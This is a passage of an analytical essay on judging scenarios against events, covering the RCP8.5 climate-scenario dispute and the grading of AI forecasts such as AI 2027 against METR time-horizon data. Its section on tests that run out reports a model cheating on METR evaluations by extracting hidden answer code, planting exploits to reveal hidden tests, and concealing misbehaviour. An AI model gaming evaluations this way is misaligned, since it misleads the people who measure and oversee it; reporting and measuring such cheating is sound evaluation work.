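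Pielke, Burgess and Ritchie (2022), in *Plausible 2005–2050 emissions scenarios project between 2 °C and 3 °C*, compared growth rates instead of totals. They examined CO2 emissions from fossil fuels and industry in the 1,164 scenarios that had enough data, drawn from those behind the IPCC's Fifth Assessment Report (AR5) and the SSP scenarios. They kept a scenario if its average growth rate from 2005 was within 0.1 percentage points a year of a benchmark, or 0.3 points in a looser version. One benchmark was the observed record up to 2020. The other added a projection to 2050 by the International Energy Agency (IEA), based on governments' stated policies.

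| Benchmark | Tolerance, points a year | AR5 scenarios left, of 1,059 | SSP scenarios left, of 105 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record, 2005–2020 | 0.1 | 64 | 7 |
| Record, 2005–2020 | 0.3 | 243 | 23 |
| Record plus IEA projection, 2005–2050 | 0.1 | 26 | 9 |
| Record plus IEA projection, 2005–2050 | 0.3 | 85 | 19 |

All the scenarios that survived the longer comparison and had temperature data led to between 2 and 3 °C of warming by 2100, with a median of 2.2 °C. SSP5-8.5 was far outside their range.

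These tolerances are tight. Over 15 years, 0.1 points a year adds up to 1.5% and 0.3 points to 4.6%, so even the looser tolerance rejected more than three quarters of all scenarios on the observed record alone. In the comparison to 2050, every scenario without climate policy failed at 0.1 points, and all but one failed at 0.3. Failing this test therefore does not show that RCP8.5 is unusually bad.

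The result also depended heavily on the IEA's projection. Among the scenarios that matched the record up to 2020, the highest emitted 60 to 80 billion tonnes (Gt) of CO2 in 2100, depending on the tolerance. Ending the comparison in 2019, before the pandemic, raised that range to 70 to 100 Gt. Adding the IEA's projection lowered the maximum to just under 40 Gt. Pielke and colleagues acknowledge that their case against more than 3 °C of warming depends on this projection. They add that the IEA had recently been revising its projections downwards, so if anything their test was too lenient towards high scenarios. This was a fair reading of the record in 2022, but it used a forecast as well as past events to rule out the high scenarios.

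An earlier study by Burgess, Ritchie, Shapland and Pielke (2021) looked for the source of the error. It split emissions into four factors:

CO2 = population × (income / population) × (energy / income) × (CO2 / energy)

In the scenarios without climate policy, emissions grew faster than they actually did, mainly because income per person and the CO2 released per unit of energy had both grown more slowly than the modellers assumed. The slower growth in CO2 per unit of energy counts against RCP8.5's coal assumption, but the slower income growth shows only that economies did worse than expected. Strandsbjerg Pedersen and colleagues (2020) also compared several generations of IPCC scenarios with actual emissions but were less critical, finding that past emission trends had varied enough to justify keeping a wide range.

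The studies also differ on whether emissions can return to a scenario after diverging from it. Pielke and colleagues argue that they cannot, because emissions that later caught up would have followed a different path. This argument holds for the scenario's pathway, but less well for the level it reaches in 2100. If coal use stays flat for the first ten of the 80 years, a 6.5-fold rise needs growth of 2.7% a year over the remaining 70, well below the 4% of the 2000s. A flat decade counts against the end point only if there is also a reason to think that rapid growth will not return, such as cheap solar power.

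Some researchers have estimated how likely RCP8.5 is, with very different results. Hausfather's 2019 article cites a study, co-written by the economist William Nordhaus, that estimated a 35% chance of emissions exceeding RCP8.5 by the end of the century. It also cites a survey of energy experts who gave RCP8.5 a 5% chance among futures without climate policy. *High radiative forcing climate scenario relevance analyzed with a ten-million-member ensemble* compares SSP5-8.5 with a set of probabilistic projections and puts the chance of emissions exceeding that scenario in 2100 at well below 1%. The three figures measure slightly different things, but the gap between 35% and 1% is too wide for an official to treat any of them as settled.

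### The decision of 2026

In *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) set out seven scenarios for the next round of climate modelling. They write that the emission levels of SSP5-8.5 "have become implausible" because of the falling cost of renewable energy, the emergence of climate policy, and recent trends in emissions. They define a plausible scenario as one whose likelihood is not negligible, and they call plausibility "a subjective judgment". They assign no probabilities to their scenarios, but under this definition, calling those emission levels implausible means judging their likelihood to be negligible.

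Detlef van Vuuren, the lead author, also led the work on the RCPs. In 2019 he told Hausfather that heating of around 8.5 watts per square metre was "not implausible", though he already thought RCP8.5 had become less likely because countries had adopted climate policies and solar and wind power had become much cheaper. By 2026 both trends had continued, there were seven more years of emissions data, and he and his colleagues judged that level of heating implausible. He may have been right both times, but nobody in 2019 could have worked out how much more evidence was needed to rule the scenario out, because no one had set a threshold.

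The new top scenario, called High, is supposed to have emissions "as high as plausible". Governments roll back climate policy in it, nations compete instead of cooperating, and renewable energy stops getting cheaper so quickly. Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, compares it with its predecessor, using one simple climate model for both:

| | SSP5-8.5 | High |
|---|---|---|
| CO2 emissions in 2100 | 126 Gt | 55 Gt |
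| Total CO2 emissions, 2024–2100 | about 7,600 Gt | 3,820 Gt |
| Median warming in 2100 | 4.7 °C | 3.3 °C |

In the same model, the 5–95% range for High is wide, from 2.6 to 4.4 °C, because nobody knows exactly how strongly the climate responds to emissions. Ruling out the emissions of SSP5-8.5 therefore does not rule out 4 °C of warming.

Van Vuuren and colleagues also raised the bottom of the range, where the evidence is simpler. In the lowest of the previous scenarios, emissions fall rapidly from 2020. Actual emissions did not, and within a few years the scenario no longer matched the record. A pathway that needs an early, sharp change can be ruled out quickly, but a few flat years can only make the top pathway doubtful, not impossible, because it needed steady growth over decades.

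### Implausible from the start, or overtaken by events

In *No, RCP8.5 Did Not Become Implausible Because of Climate Policy*, Pielke argues that a scenario's plausibility depends on the theory and evidence available when modellers build it, and that later events cannot make a plausible scenario implausible. By this standard, he holds, RCP8.5 was already implausible in 2011 because of three assumptions. First, the modellers extrapolated China's rapid coal growth of the 2000s and set no geological limit on supply, so the scenario required about five times the world's proven coal reserves. Second, they assumed coal would replace oil as a source of liquid fuel on a large scale. Third, they assumed the cost of solar panels would fall more slowly than its fifty-year trend. Pielke therefore sees cheaper solar power as the continuation of a trend the modellers had left out, rather than a surprise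 that overturned a sound scenario.

The energy analyst Liebreich, in *RCP 8.5 is officially bollox*, argues for an even earlier date, 2006, when China set a target of using 20% less energy per unit of income by 2010. He thinks the target should have ruled out RCP8.5 before its publication. That is hard to accept, because emissions kept tracking RCP8.5 for several years after 2006.

People closer to the scenarios have a different view of how plausible RCP8.5 was in 2011. Chris Smith, one of van Vuuren's co-authors, told McSweeney and colleagues that it "wasn't an implausible future" in 2010 but has become implausible because of what the world has done since. At the time, emissions had risen by 30% in ten years, and clean energy was still expensive in most countries.

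Hausfather, Peters and Forster, in *On the death of RCP8.5*, take a position between the two. They say that RCP8.5 was always a worst case and never a likely outcome, even without climate policy. They concede that a tripling of emissions by 2100 "may never have been particularly plausible", but they think a doubling was possible in 2011 and that the world has since moved away from it. They estimate that current policies lead to about 2.8 °C of warming, 1.7 °C less than under RCP8.5. They attribute only about 0.7 °C of that difference to progress in policy and technology, because the average no-policy scenario led to 3.5 °C.

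The 0.7 °C figure is rough because it comes from the average of an ensemble of opportunity. Hausfather and colleagues give it some support by citing estimates of 3.5 and 3.6 °C that two organisations made before the 2015 Paris Agreement. They also point out that technology and policy are hard to separate. Solar panels, for example, became cheap partly because Germany and Japan subsidised them and China invested heavily in making them.

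Pielke's point about solar costs is strong, because anyone could have looked up the trend in 2011. His point about coal is weaker. Reserves are the deposits that companies can extract at current prices with current technology, so they can grow when prices rise or technology improves. Total resources, which include undiscovered and more expensive deposits, are much larger. Van Vuuren and colleagues acknowledge that the new High scenario also uses considerably more fossil fuel than the known reserves, though considerably less than the total resources. Pielke objects to High for this reason too. Anyone who accepts High, however, can't reject RCP8.5 only because it exceeds the reserves, and has to explain why RCP8.5's coal use was out of reach when High's fossil fuel use is not.

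Updating scenarios more often is the remedy if RCP8.5 was sound until events overtook it. If it was unsound from the start, more frequent updates would only repeat the mistake, and scenarios need stricter vetting instead. The evidence partly supports both explanations.

Much of the rest of the argument disappears once the tests are set side by side:

| Question | Result for RCP8.5 or SSP5-8.5 |
|---|---|
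| Did it fit the evidence available when modellers built it? | No, according to Pielke; yes, according to Smith (2010–2011) |
| Was it the likely course without climate policy? | No, from 2011 on |
| Did its total CO2 emissions match the record? | Yes, in 2020 (Schwalm and colleagues) |
| Did its annual emissions match the record? | Roughly, until the early 2010s |
| Did its growth rate match the record and the IEA's projection? | No, in 2022 (Pielke and colleagues) |
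| Is its likelihood more than negligible? | No, in 2026 (Van Vuuren and colleagues) |

### What to settle beforehand

Most of this confusion was avoidable. When publishing a scenario, a team can state the scenario's purpose, what would make the team withdraw it, and who will decide.

Which test applies to a scenario depends on what the scenario is used for. RCP8.5 was a reasonable input for physicists who wanted a strong signal, and it remained usable for that purpose after its coal assumption had failed. For an engineer designing a sea wall, even a scenario with a 1% chance may be worth planning for. RCP8.5 was a bad basis from the beginning for estimating what climate policy has achieved, because it makes the achievement look more than twice as large as Hausfather and colleagues think it was. A team can withdraw a scenario from one use and keep it for another if it listed the uses.

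A rule for retiring a scenario needs an observable, a threshold and a waiting period. For RCP8.5, the rule could have been to withdraw it as a description of the energy system once coal use was a set percentage below the pathway. If coal use had stayed flat while the pathway rose by 2.4% a year, the gap would have reached 10% after about four and a half years and 20% after about nine and a half. The lower threshold would be reached sooner, but a deep recession could trigger it falsely. A waiting period of two or three years would prevent most false triggers. The rule should also specify whether forecasts count as evidence, since the IEA's projection ruled out scenarios that the historical record alone had not.

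Nobody had the job of applying such a rule to RCP8.5. The IPCC used the pathway in its reports but says that it neither develops nor owns scenarios. In its 2021 report it assigned no likelihoods to the scenarios it assessed, but noted that the likelihood of those with very high emissions "is considered low". ScenarioMIP, the group behind the 2026 paper, chooses scenarios once per round of climate modelling. It began the latest round with a meeting in June 2023 and sent drafts out twice for comment. Van Vuuren and his co-authors submitted the paper in December 2024. It came out 16 months later, nine years after Ritchie and Dowlatabadi published their critique of the coal assumption. In the meantime, no one could withdraw RCP8.5, though individual researchers could stop using it.

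The delay also did political damage. In May 2025 the White House listed federal agencies' use of RCP8.5 as an example of misleading science. A year later President Trump claimed that the UN's top climate committee had admitted its projections were wrong, although the IPCC had not made the decision and the pathway was not a prediction. A published rule would not have stopped him from saying this, but researchers could have responded by citing a condition set in 2011 and the year coal use met it.

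AI scenario writers can act faster, because no years-long supercomputer runs depend on their choices. They also need to, because a three-year wait, though reasonable for a pathway that runs to 2100, would take up most of the period covered by a scenario published in 2026 and ending in 2030.

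## Comparing AI scenarios with what has happened

To avoid a dispute like the one over RCP8.5, anyone who compares an AI scenario with events should make five choices in order and write them down:

1. Name the observables and the rule for reading each one. "Coding ability" is too vague. "The highest 80% time horizon METR has published, counting cheating as failure" is specific enough that two people would write down the same number.
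2. Fix the comparison date, if possible before looking at the data.
3. Score each observable, either by checking whether it lies inside the scenario's range or by estimating how fast it has moved compared with the scenario.
4. Combine the scores and state how much weight each one gets.
5. Redo the calculation with other reasonable choices and report how much the answer changes.

### The grading of AI 2027

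*AI 2027* suits this procedure. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, graded its own predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026). It scored 15 quantitative predictions, seven of them about computing power. Others were about a coding benchmark, the coding time horizon, the revenue and valuation of the leading AI company, and "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up research on AI software.

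For each prediction they estimated a pace of progress. A pace of 1 means that events kept up with the scenario, and 0.5 means that they moved half as fast. When the scenario gives dates for a quantity, one can calculate the pace like this:

pace = time the scenario takes to reach a value / time the world took to reach it

OpenAI's valuation rose from $300 billion in April 2025, when *AI 2027* came out, to $500 billion in October. In the scenario, valuations reach $500 billion in June. The rise took six or seven months, compared with two or three in the scenario, so the actual pace was between 30% and 50% of the scenario's. Eli Lifland later wrote in a comment on the blog Second Thoughts that the group's own figure was 44%.

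Overall, the group concluded that progress ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The answer changes with the method of averaging, and so do the dates that follow from it. In *AI 2027*, the takeoff from fully automated coding to superintelligence fills the year 2027, which is 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing those months by the pace gives new dates:

| Method | Pace | Takeoff begins | Takeoff ends |
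|---|---|---|---|
| Average by category, lowest version | 58% | April 2028 | January 2030 |
| Headline figure | 65% | December 2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Mean of the 15 predictions | 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| Median of the 15 predictions | 84% | May 2027 | July 2028 |

The group averages by category because computing power would otherwise make up almost half of the result, and it considers computing power less central to the pace of AI progress than other areas. This reason is sensible, but averaging by category also means that a category with one shaky estimate can count as much as a category with seven predictions. The group expects computing power and research staff to grow more slowly. It adjusted for this using its forecasting model, not the grading, and moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

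Later in 2026 the group raised its estimate of the pace to about 75% in July and to between 70% and 90% in August. The financial measures had started to change earlier. A few months after the grading, Lifland wrote that revenue was further ahead of the scenario than before and valuation was now about on trend. A company's valuation changes mostly when it raises money, so a comparison made just before a funding round can produce an estimated pace half as high as one made just after it.

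### Two curves and two starting points

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real programming problems. In *AI 2027*, the best score rises from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5%, a rise of 2.5 points, or 19% of the scenario's 13-point rise. However, Aaron Staley, replying to tdo (2025) in the LessWrong thread *tdko's Shortform*, put the best score when *AI 2027* was published at about 64%. From that starting point, the actual rise was about half of the scenario's.

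The result for the time horizon depends on which of two curves the grader uses. METR's 80% horizon moved at 0.66 times the pace of the curve on the graph originally published with the timelines model, but that graph contained an error. The horizon moved at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the same model in which the scenario's timeline comes true.

After GPT-5 came out, a reader in the LessWrong thread compared its 25 minutes with the roughly 4 hours that an *AI 2027* graph showed for the end of 2025, and called the gap strong evidence against the model. A grader checking whether the published claim was right should use the published curve, because readers had no other. The corrected curve is better for deciding whether the model is worth using again.

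The authors also judged most of their qualitative predictions to be on pace. Some of these were hard to get wrong. The authors called their description of how companies train a model to follow a written specification an easy prediction, since it was already true when they published. They also counted it in their favour that companies now update models "frequently", but a reader objected that they had never said how often that was. One prediction was clearly wrong. The scenario gives the leading company a lead of 3 to 9 months over its competitors, but the authors put the actual lead among the top American companies at 0 to 2 months. A company with such a small lead has much less room to slow down for safety.

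### The dispute over uplift

Uplift had a pace of only 17%. A critic writing on Second Thoughts argued that this was the most important item, because the scenario's takeoff depends on AI speeding up its own development. On this view, the 65% mainly reflects benchmark scores and data centre construction, which are less directly related to what AI can do in the real world.

Lifland and his co-author Daniel Kokotajlo replied that the 17% was misleading. Nobody can observe uplift directly, so any estimate of it is an educated guess. In a randomised trial of early-2025 tools, METR found that open-source developers took longer when they could use AI. Anthropic surveyed its technical staff, whose median estimate was that AI doubled their coding speed. Even if coding speed did double, AI research as a whole would speed up by much less, because researchers also have to wait for computing power.

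By early 2026 the group thought its original estimate of uplift in April 2025 had been too high. Its new estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as its old estimate for April. It still measured the pace from the old starting value, which made the growth look very small.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the choice of starting value matters. Suppose the authors first estimated uplift at 1.20 for April 2025 and predicted 1.50 for December. They later revised the April figure to 1.05 and estimated that uplift in December was actually 1.25. Measured from the original April figure, uplift rose by 0.05 out of a predicted 0.30, a pace of 17%. Measured from the revised figure, it rose by 0.20 out of the same predicted 0.30, a pace of 67%. If uplift is one of five equally weighted categories, this difference changes the overall pace by 10 percentage points.

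Kokotajlo said that the actual line had about the slope they expected but started lower. This answers the charge that uplift grew at a sixth of the expected speed, but it does not fully answer the critic, because a line that starts lower also reaches any given level later. In the example, starting at 1.05 instead of 1.20 causes a delay of four or five months even at the predicted speed. Kokotajlo also replied that revenue, which had by then overtaken the scenario, is also closely related to what AI can do in the real world. The critic corrected the article after these comments.

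### Newer evidence on AI 2027

In November 2026, METR published a heavily redacted study of how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the study found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (interval roughly 1.3 to 3 times). AI probably caused most of the acceleration. Zvi considers this several months ahead of *AI 2027*, in which uplift reaches 1.9 at the end of 2026.

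That comparison is uncertain because METR's factor of two covers every cause of faster progress, while the scenario's 1.9 covers only AI's contribution. If AI caused just over half of the extra speed, it sped up progress by a factor of about 1.5, and events were behind the scenario. The interval is also consistent with both conclusions.

Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reaches the opposite conclusion, using data on OpenAI's internal use of AI. From June to October 2026, the length of real research tasks that AI completed there with 80% success grew far more slowly than in the *AI 2027* scenario. Naam argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks, which a computer can mark right or wrong, over the messier work of a real company. He and Zvi could both be right about the data, because AI can speed up research a lot while failing at long tasks if researchers give it many short ones.

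The forecast for the end of 2026 will be a stricter test. The central path of the *AI 2027* timelines model has the 80% horizon reaching about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by then. In May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. The horizon would have to double about every six weeks to reach 120 hours by the end of the year.

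### What a pace ratio leaves open

Some of a scenario's predictions can come true even if its causal claims are wrong. The central causal claim in *AI 2027* is that AI systems speed up AI research, which produces better systems, which speed up research further. Revenue and data centres could grow as fast as the scenario predicts without this loop, for example because companies buy AI to answer customers' emails. A commenter on Second Thoughts described *AI 2027* as two stories, one of fairly ordinary progress until early 2027 and one of a sudden leap afterwards. Accurate predictions about the period of ordinary progress are weak evidence that the leap will happen.

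A critic wrote that people who expect explosive AI progress and people who expect a slower, more complicated path make much the same predictions until AI is about as capable as humans. Lifland disagreed and expects useful evidence before then, though he thinks it will need careful interpretation.

If the loop works, uplift should rise as coding ability rises. In the February grading, the time horizon was on pace with the corrected curve while uplift was far behind, although the revised starting estimate explains part of the gap. Averaging the two measures hides this difference. Anyone testing the causal story should instead record how much uplift rises each time the time horizon doubles.

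Dividing the scenario's dates by the pace also assumes that every later step will be late in the same proportion. That may not be true if the takeoff starts only once AI can do all of the coding. Falling slightly short of that threshold could delay the takeoff for years, but the later steps could still happen as fast as in the scenario once AI crossed it. Kokotajlo's and Lifland's own forecasts did not simply follow the ratio. In February, Kokotajlo's median date for full coding automation was 2029, with superintelligence about a year later. Lifland's was in the early 2030s, with superintelligence about two years later.

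### The OECD paths against 2026 data

With the growth rules of Hobbs and colleagues, one can calculate where each OECD path should be today. At an 80% success rate, the starting value is GPT-5's 26 minutes in August 2025. After n doublings the horizon is 26 × 2^n minutes, and the scenarios differ in how many months t it takes to get there:

- Progress Slows: t = 7 × (1.3^n − 1) / 0.3
- Progress Continues: t = 7n
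- Progress Accelerates: t = 7 × (1 − 0.9^n) / 0.1

In Progress Stalls, the horizon doubles once, to 52 minutes, and stays there. The results are:

| Member | May 2026 | November 2026 | May 2027 | Reaches 3 h 6 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress Stalls | 52 min | 52 min | 52 min | Never |
| Progress Slows | 62 min | 97 min | 142 min | Autumn 2027 |
| Progress Continues | 63 min | 115 min | 208 min | April 2027 |
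| Progress Accelerates | 64 min | 127 min | 272 min | February 2027 |

In May 2026, METR reported a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes (186 minutes) for Mythos Preview, almost three times the highest value in any scenario for that month. The horizon reached this level nine months earlier than in the fastest scenario. Going from 26 to 186 minutes in nine months means doubling about every 3.2 months.

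This result does not depend much on the choices behind it. The paper's mid-2030 figures imply that growth starts around November 2025 instead of August, but a later start lowers the growing paths and widens the gap. METR also changed its set of tasks between the two measurements. The true value could be on the plateau of Progress Stalls only if the new tasks exaggerated the horizon by a factor of 3.6. That is unlikely, because METR's new estimates for older models mostly stayed within the old confidence intervals.

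The evidence therefore counts strongly against Progress Stalls, at least for software. Its defenders could argue that the plateau will begin later and at a higher level, which is possible, but that is a new scenario and needs new numbers. Or they could adopt "AI as a Narrow Tool", the variant in which AI improves at coding and mathematics but not more generally.

Some evidence from November 2026 fits that variant. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR had models design new tests of AI ability and that its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. But in the variant, AI systems still lose coherence on longer tasks, which is hard to reconcile with an 80% success rate on three-hour tasks. The software data also cannot show whether progress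 in robotics or social skills has stalled, so a full test of the scenario would need new scores on all nine OECD indicators.

The measurement does not help to choose among the other three scenarios. Their paths were only two minutes apart in May 2026, so a value of 186 minutes is about equally strong evidence against each. The rapid growth does not necessarily support Progress Accelerates, because a jump followed by slow growth would fit Progress Slows better.

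Waiting will help less than one might hope. Suppose that the authors restart the three growing paths from 186 minutes in May 2026 and keep their rules:

| Member | May 2027 | May 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Progress Slows | 9 hours | 20 hours |
| Progress Continues | 10 hours | 33 hours |
| Progress Accelerates | 11 hours | 49 hours |

After a year, the scenarios' paths are still too close together for METR's measurements to distinguish them. The paths are far apart after two years, but they become distinguishable only above 16 hours, where METR considers measurements with the tasks it used in May 2026 unreliable.

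### Tests that run out, and models that cheat

Only five of the 228 tasks in METR's set were 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder. If a model succeeds at nearly all the shorter ones, METR has very little data for estimating the model's limit.

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In others, it put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. The 50% time horizon depended on how METR treated these attempts:

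| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The highest is about 24 times the lowest. That is 4.6 doublings, or 32 months of progress at the OECD's trend of one doubling every seven months. Discarding the attempts gives such a wide interval because it leaves no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

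Whether cheating counts as success also affects the OECD comparison. At a 50% success rate, Progress Stalls levels off at about 4.6 hours, and the other three paths are between 6.2 and 6.8 hours at the end of June 2026. METR's standard interval of 5 to 40 hours contains those three and narrowly excludes Progress Stalls. This agrees with the result for Mythos Preview but is much weaker. If cheating counts as success, the model's time horizon matches the one Progress Continues would reach in August 2029.

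It makes sense to count cheating as failure when testing the OECD scenarios, because they are about tasks that AI systems can complete. When testing *AI 2027*, cheating is also worth measuring in its own right. In the scenario's account of late 2025, a model hides its failure on a task only "in a few rigged demos". In its 2026 evaluation, METR described both cheating and concealing misbehaviour as overt tendencies of GPT-5.6 Sol. Rates of cheating are easier to compare over time if the instructions stay constant, because METR believes that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often models cheat.

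METR doesn't measure every model. In May 2026, it had no time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5, and it warned readers not to treat its chart as a complete record of the most capable systems. Companies also have stronger models that they have not released. The highest published horizon is therefore closer to a minimum for what the best system can do. This strengthens the case against the Progress Stalls scenario but makes it risky to conclude that a fast scenario is behind schedule.

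METR has started using other tasks. When METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 in September, it tested the model on five tasks, including a restricted version of a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. In November it added much longer and more open-ended tasks to its time-horizon measurements. METR's report on this work, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that those capabilities are getting harder to measure. New tasks can raise the highest level of capability that can be measured, but a tester has to check that older models get similar results on the old and new tasks before joining the two series.

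Benchmarks scored in percentages have a ceiling too. As scores approach it, each further point becomes harder to gain, and progress can look slow even if the models are improving quickly. Together, the models that Epoch AI had run on SWE-bench Verified solved 87% of the problems. *AI 2027* predicted that a single model would score 85% by mid-2025, which was close to the most that anyone had shown to be possible.

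### How forecasters did

Forecasts are easier to score than scenarios. Around the end of 2024, 421 people predicted how AI would develop in 2025, in a survey by the AI Digest. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results. The last column below shows the actual gain as a share of the predicted gain:

| Quantity | At the start | Median forecast | Result | Actual / predicted gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
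| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 106% |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 78% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 174% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 135% |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 102% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | 227% |

These ratios also depend on the starting point. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, raising the best SWE-bench score to 71.7%. Measured from that score, the actual gain was 56% of the predicted one.

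The forecasters expected rapid progress, and half of them thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Progress in 2025 still matched or exceeded their median forecast on four of the five benchmarks, although it ran at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*. The two comparisons use mostly different quantities, but they suggest that *AI 2027* received a low grade more because its scenario was very fast than because progress in 2025 was slow.

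The survey also asked for probabilities, which can be scored with the Brier score. This is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where an event that happens counts as 1. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings went up, so the score is (0.4² + 0.35² + 0.7²) / 3, or about 0.26. Someone who said 50% every time would have done slightly better, with 0.25. Three questions are too few to judge anyone, but with a few dozen the score would start to show who forecasts well. A fourth question, on persuasion, had no answer because OpenAI removed the category from its framework during the year. Observables should come with a rule, set in advance, for such cases.

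Forecasters who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well over one year as those who expected them later, so accuracy over that year did not settle the larger disagreement. People can agree about next year's benchmark scores and still disagree about what the scores mean for the economy or for AI research.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and people with strong forecasting records, found a more consistent error. It reported in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The institute could find this error because its experts had given answers it could compare with results. If the experts the OECD consulted had said by what date they expected a three-hour horizon at 80% success, a tester could now work out how far off they were.

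## Counting surprises

The comparisons so far used quantities named in advance, but a tester also needs to know what happened that the ensemble left out. A surprise is a development that the ensemble, as written beforehand, did not contain or placed outside its envelope. Whether an event counts depends on the ensemble's dated text, not on whether anyone felt surprised, so the same event can be a surprise relative to one edition and not the next.

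Fixing the date is difficult. Hobbs and colleagues stopped collecting evidence in October 2025 and published in February 2026. The older British set, *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) from the Government Office for Science (GO-Science), is dated January 2024 but came out in April 2025. Authors may have added something during such a gap. If a tester drops only the events from the gap that the text mentions, every remaining event from the gap counts as a surprise, and the ensemble looks worse than it is. It is fairer to drop them all, unless there is good evidence that the text did not change. Some incidents also stay secret for months, and whether the authors could have known about these depends on the date of disclosure.

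### Whose expectations count

The economist G. L. S. Shackle developed a theory of surprise because he thought probability unsuited to decisions that people face only once. In *Expectation in Economics* (1949), he proposed measuring beliefs by potential surprise, the surprise a person would feel if a given thing happened. It runs from zero, for what seems perfectly possible, to a maximum, for what seems impossible. As with plausibility, the values need not add up to a fixed total, so ten rival outcomes can all have a value of zero. Calling four futures plausible assigns each a low potential surprise. The value for "A or B" is the lower of the two values, so adding a scenario to a set can lower the set's potential surprise but never raise it.

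Shackle also separated counter-expected events, which a person has considered and rejected, from unexpected events, which the person never thought of. A counter-expected event reveals a mistaken judgement, while an unexpected event reveals a gap in imagination. An outsider can tell them apart only if the scenario authors kept a list of what they rejected.

Robert Kates and William Clark's *Environmental Surprise* (1996) applied the idea to hazards, again defining surprise as a gap between what people expected and what they perceive. *Imaginable Surprise in Global Change Science* (Schneider, Turner and Morehouse Garriga, 1998) tied surprise to a particular group by defining an imaginable surprise as an event that departs from the expectations of some definable community, although other people may have anticipated it. Few large events surprise everyone, so this category is more useful in practice.

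Some of the experts whom Hobbs and colleagues consulted found superintelligence plausible by 2030, while others doubted that AI would match people even within decades. The arrival of superintelligence in 2030 would therefore surprise only some of them. It would not be a surprise relative to the OECD text, which includes it as a variant.

### Five kinds of surprise

The British scenarios of June 2026 can illustrate all five kinds:

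| Kind of surprise | Example |
|---|---|
| A value outside the envelope | Firms use AI less in 2030 than in Slow Burn |
| An event that no member mentions | Leading developers pause training for safety reasons |
| An unforeseen combination | AI outperforms experts at nearly everything, but firms hardly use it |
| The right outcome by another mechanism | Progress slows because developers hold back, not because chips or data run short |
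| The right event at the wrong time | The market correction of 2028 comes in early 2027 |

The Government Office for Science describes adoption in Slow Burn as the "lowest plausible level" for 2030, so a lower level would count as a surprise, but the office gives no percentage. About one in four firms used AI in 2026, and the office expects wider use even in Slow Burn, so a share below a quarter in 2030 would clearly count. For higher shares, the tester and the office would have to agree on a threshold.

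A new combination of values is easy to overlook because each value can lie within the range the scenarios cover. The office scores each of its five scenarios from 1 to 5 on six uncertainties. Capability reaches 5 only in Take-Off, where adoption scores 4. A future with capability at 5 and adoption at 1 would be within both ranges but unlike any of the scenarios. The office mentions this possibility in a list of limitations, noting that law, culture or restricted access could keep adoption low, but an official who tests a plan against only the five scenarios will not encounter it.

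The office also warns that a point made in one scenario may apply to all of them, and that the real future will mix their elements. Taken literally, this means no mixture of those elements could count as a surprise. A tester can account for the warning by reporting such mixtures separately from other kinds of surprise.

If a scenario gets the cause of an outcome wrong, the error matters for plans that address that cause. In Open Frontier, progress slows after 2028 because a geopolitical conflict disrupts the chip supply. A government that stockpiled chips to prepare for this would gain little if progress slowed because developers stopped training instead.

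Predicted dates need a tolerance, since hardly any event happens exactly on schedule. One option is a quarter of the lead time. The lead time from June 2026 to a correction in the middle of 2028 is 24 months, so the correction would count as on time if it came up to six months early or late. When many dates slip together, a single pace ratio, like the one for *AI 2027*, describes the error better than a list of separate surprises.

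### Why a bare count means little

Suppose one ensemble produced five surprises in ten developments checked, and another produced eight in eighty. The first did much worse, with a surprise rate of 50% against 10%. The number of developments checked therefore matters as much as the number of surprises. It has to include unsurprising developments, such as prices that fell as expected and laws that did not pass, which few people remember when they look back on a year.

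The count also depends on how finely the tester divides events. A cheap, capable and freely available model from an unexpected country could count as one surprise or as four. A tester who chooses how to divide events after reading the ensemble can produce almost any total.

Hindsight then distorts the judging. Before President Nixon's visits to Beijing and Moscow in 1972, Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students how likely various outcomes were, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. They later asked the students to recall their answers. *"I Knew It Would Happen"* (1975) reports that when students believed an event had happened, they tended to remember giving it a higher probability than they had. A judge who knows the outcome can similarly misread a vague sentence in a 2024 scenario as a warning about an event in 2026.

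### A protocol

The following steps deal with these problems:

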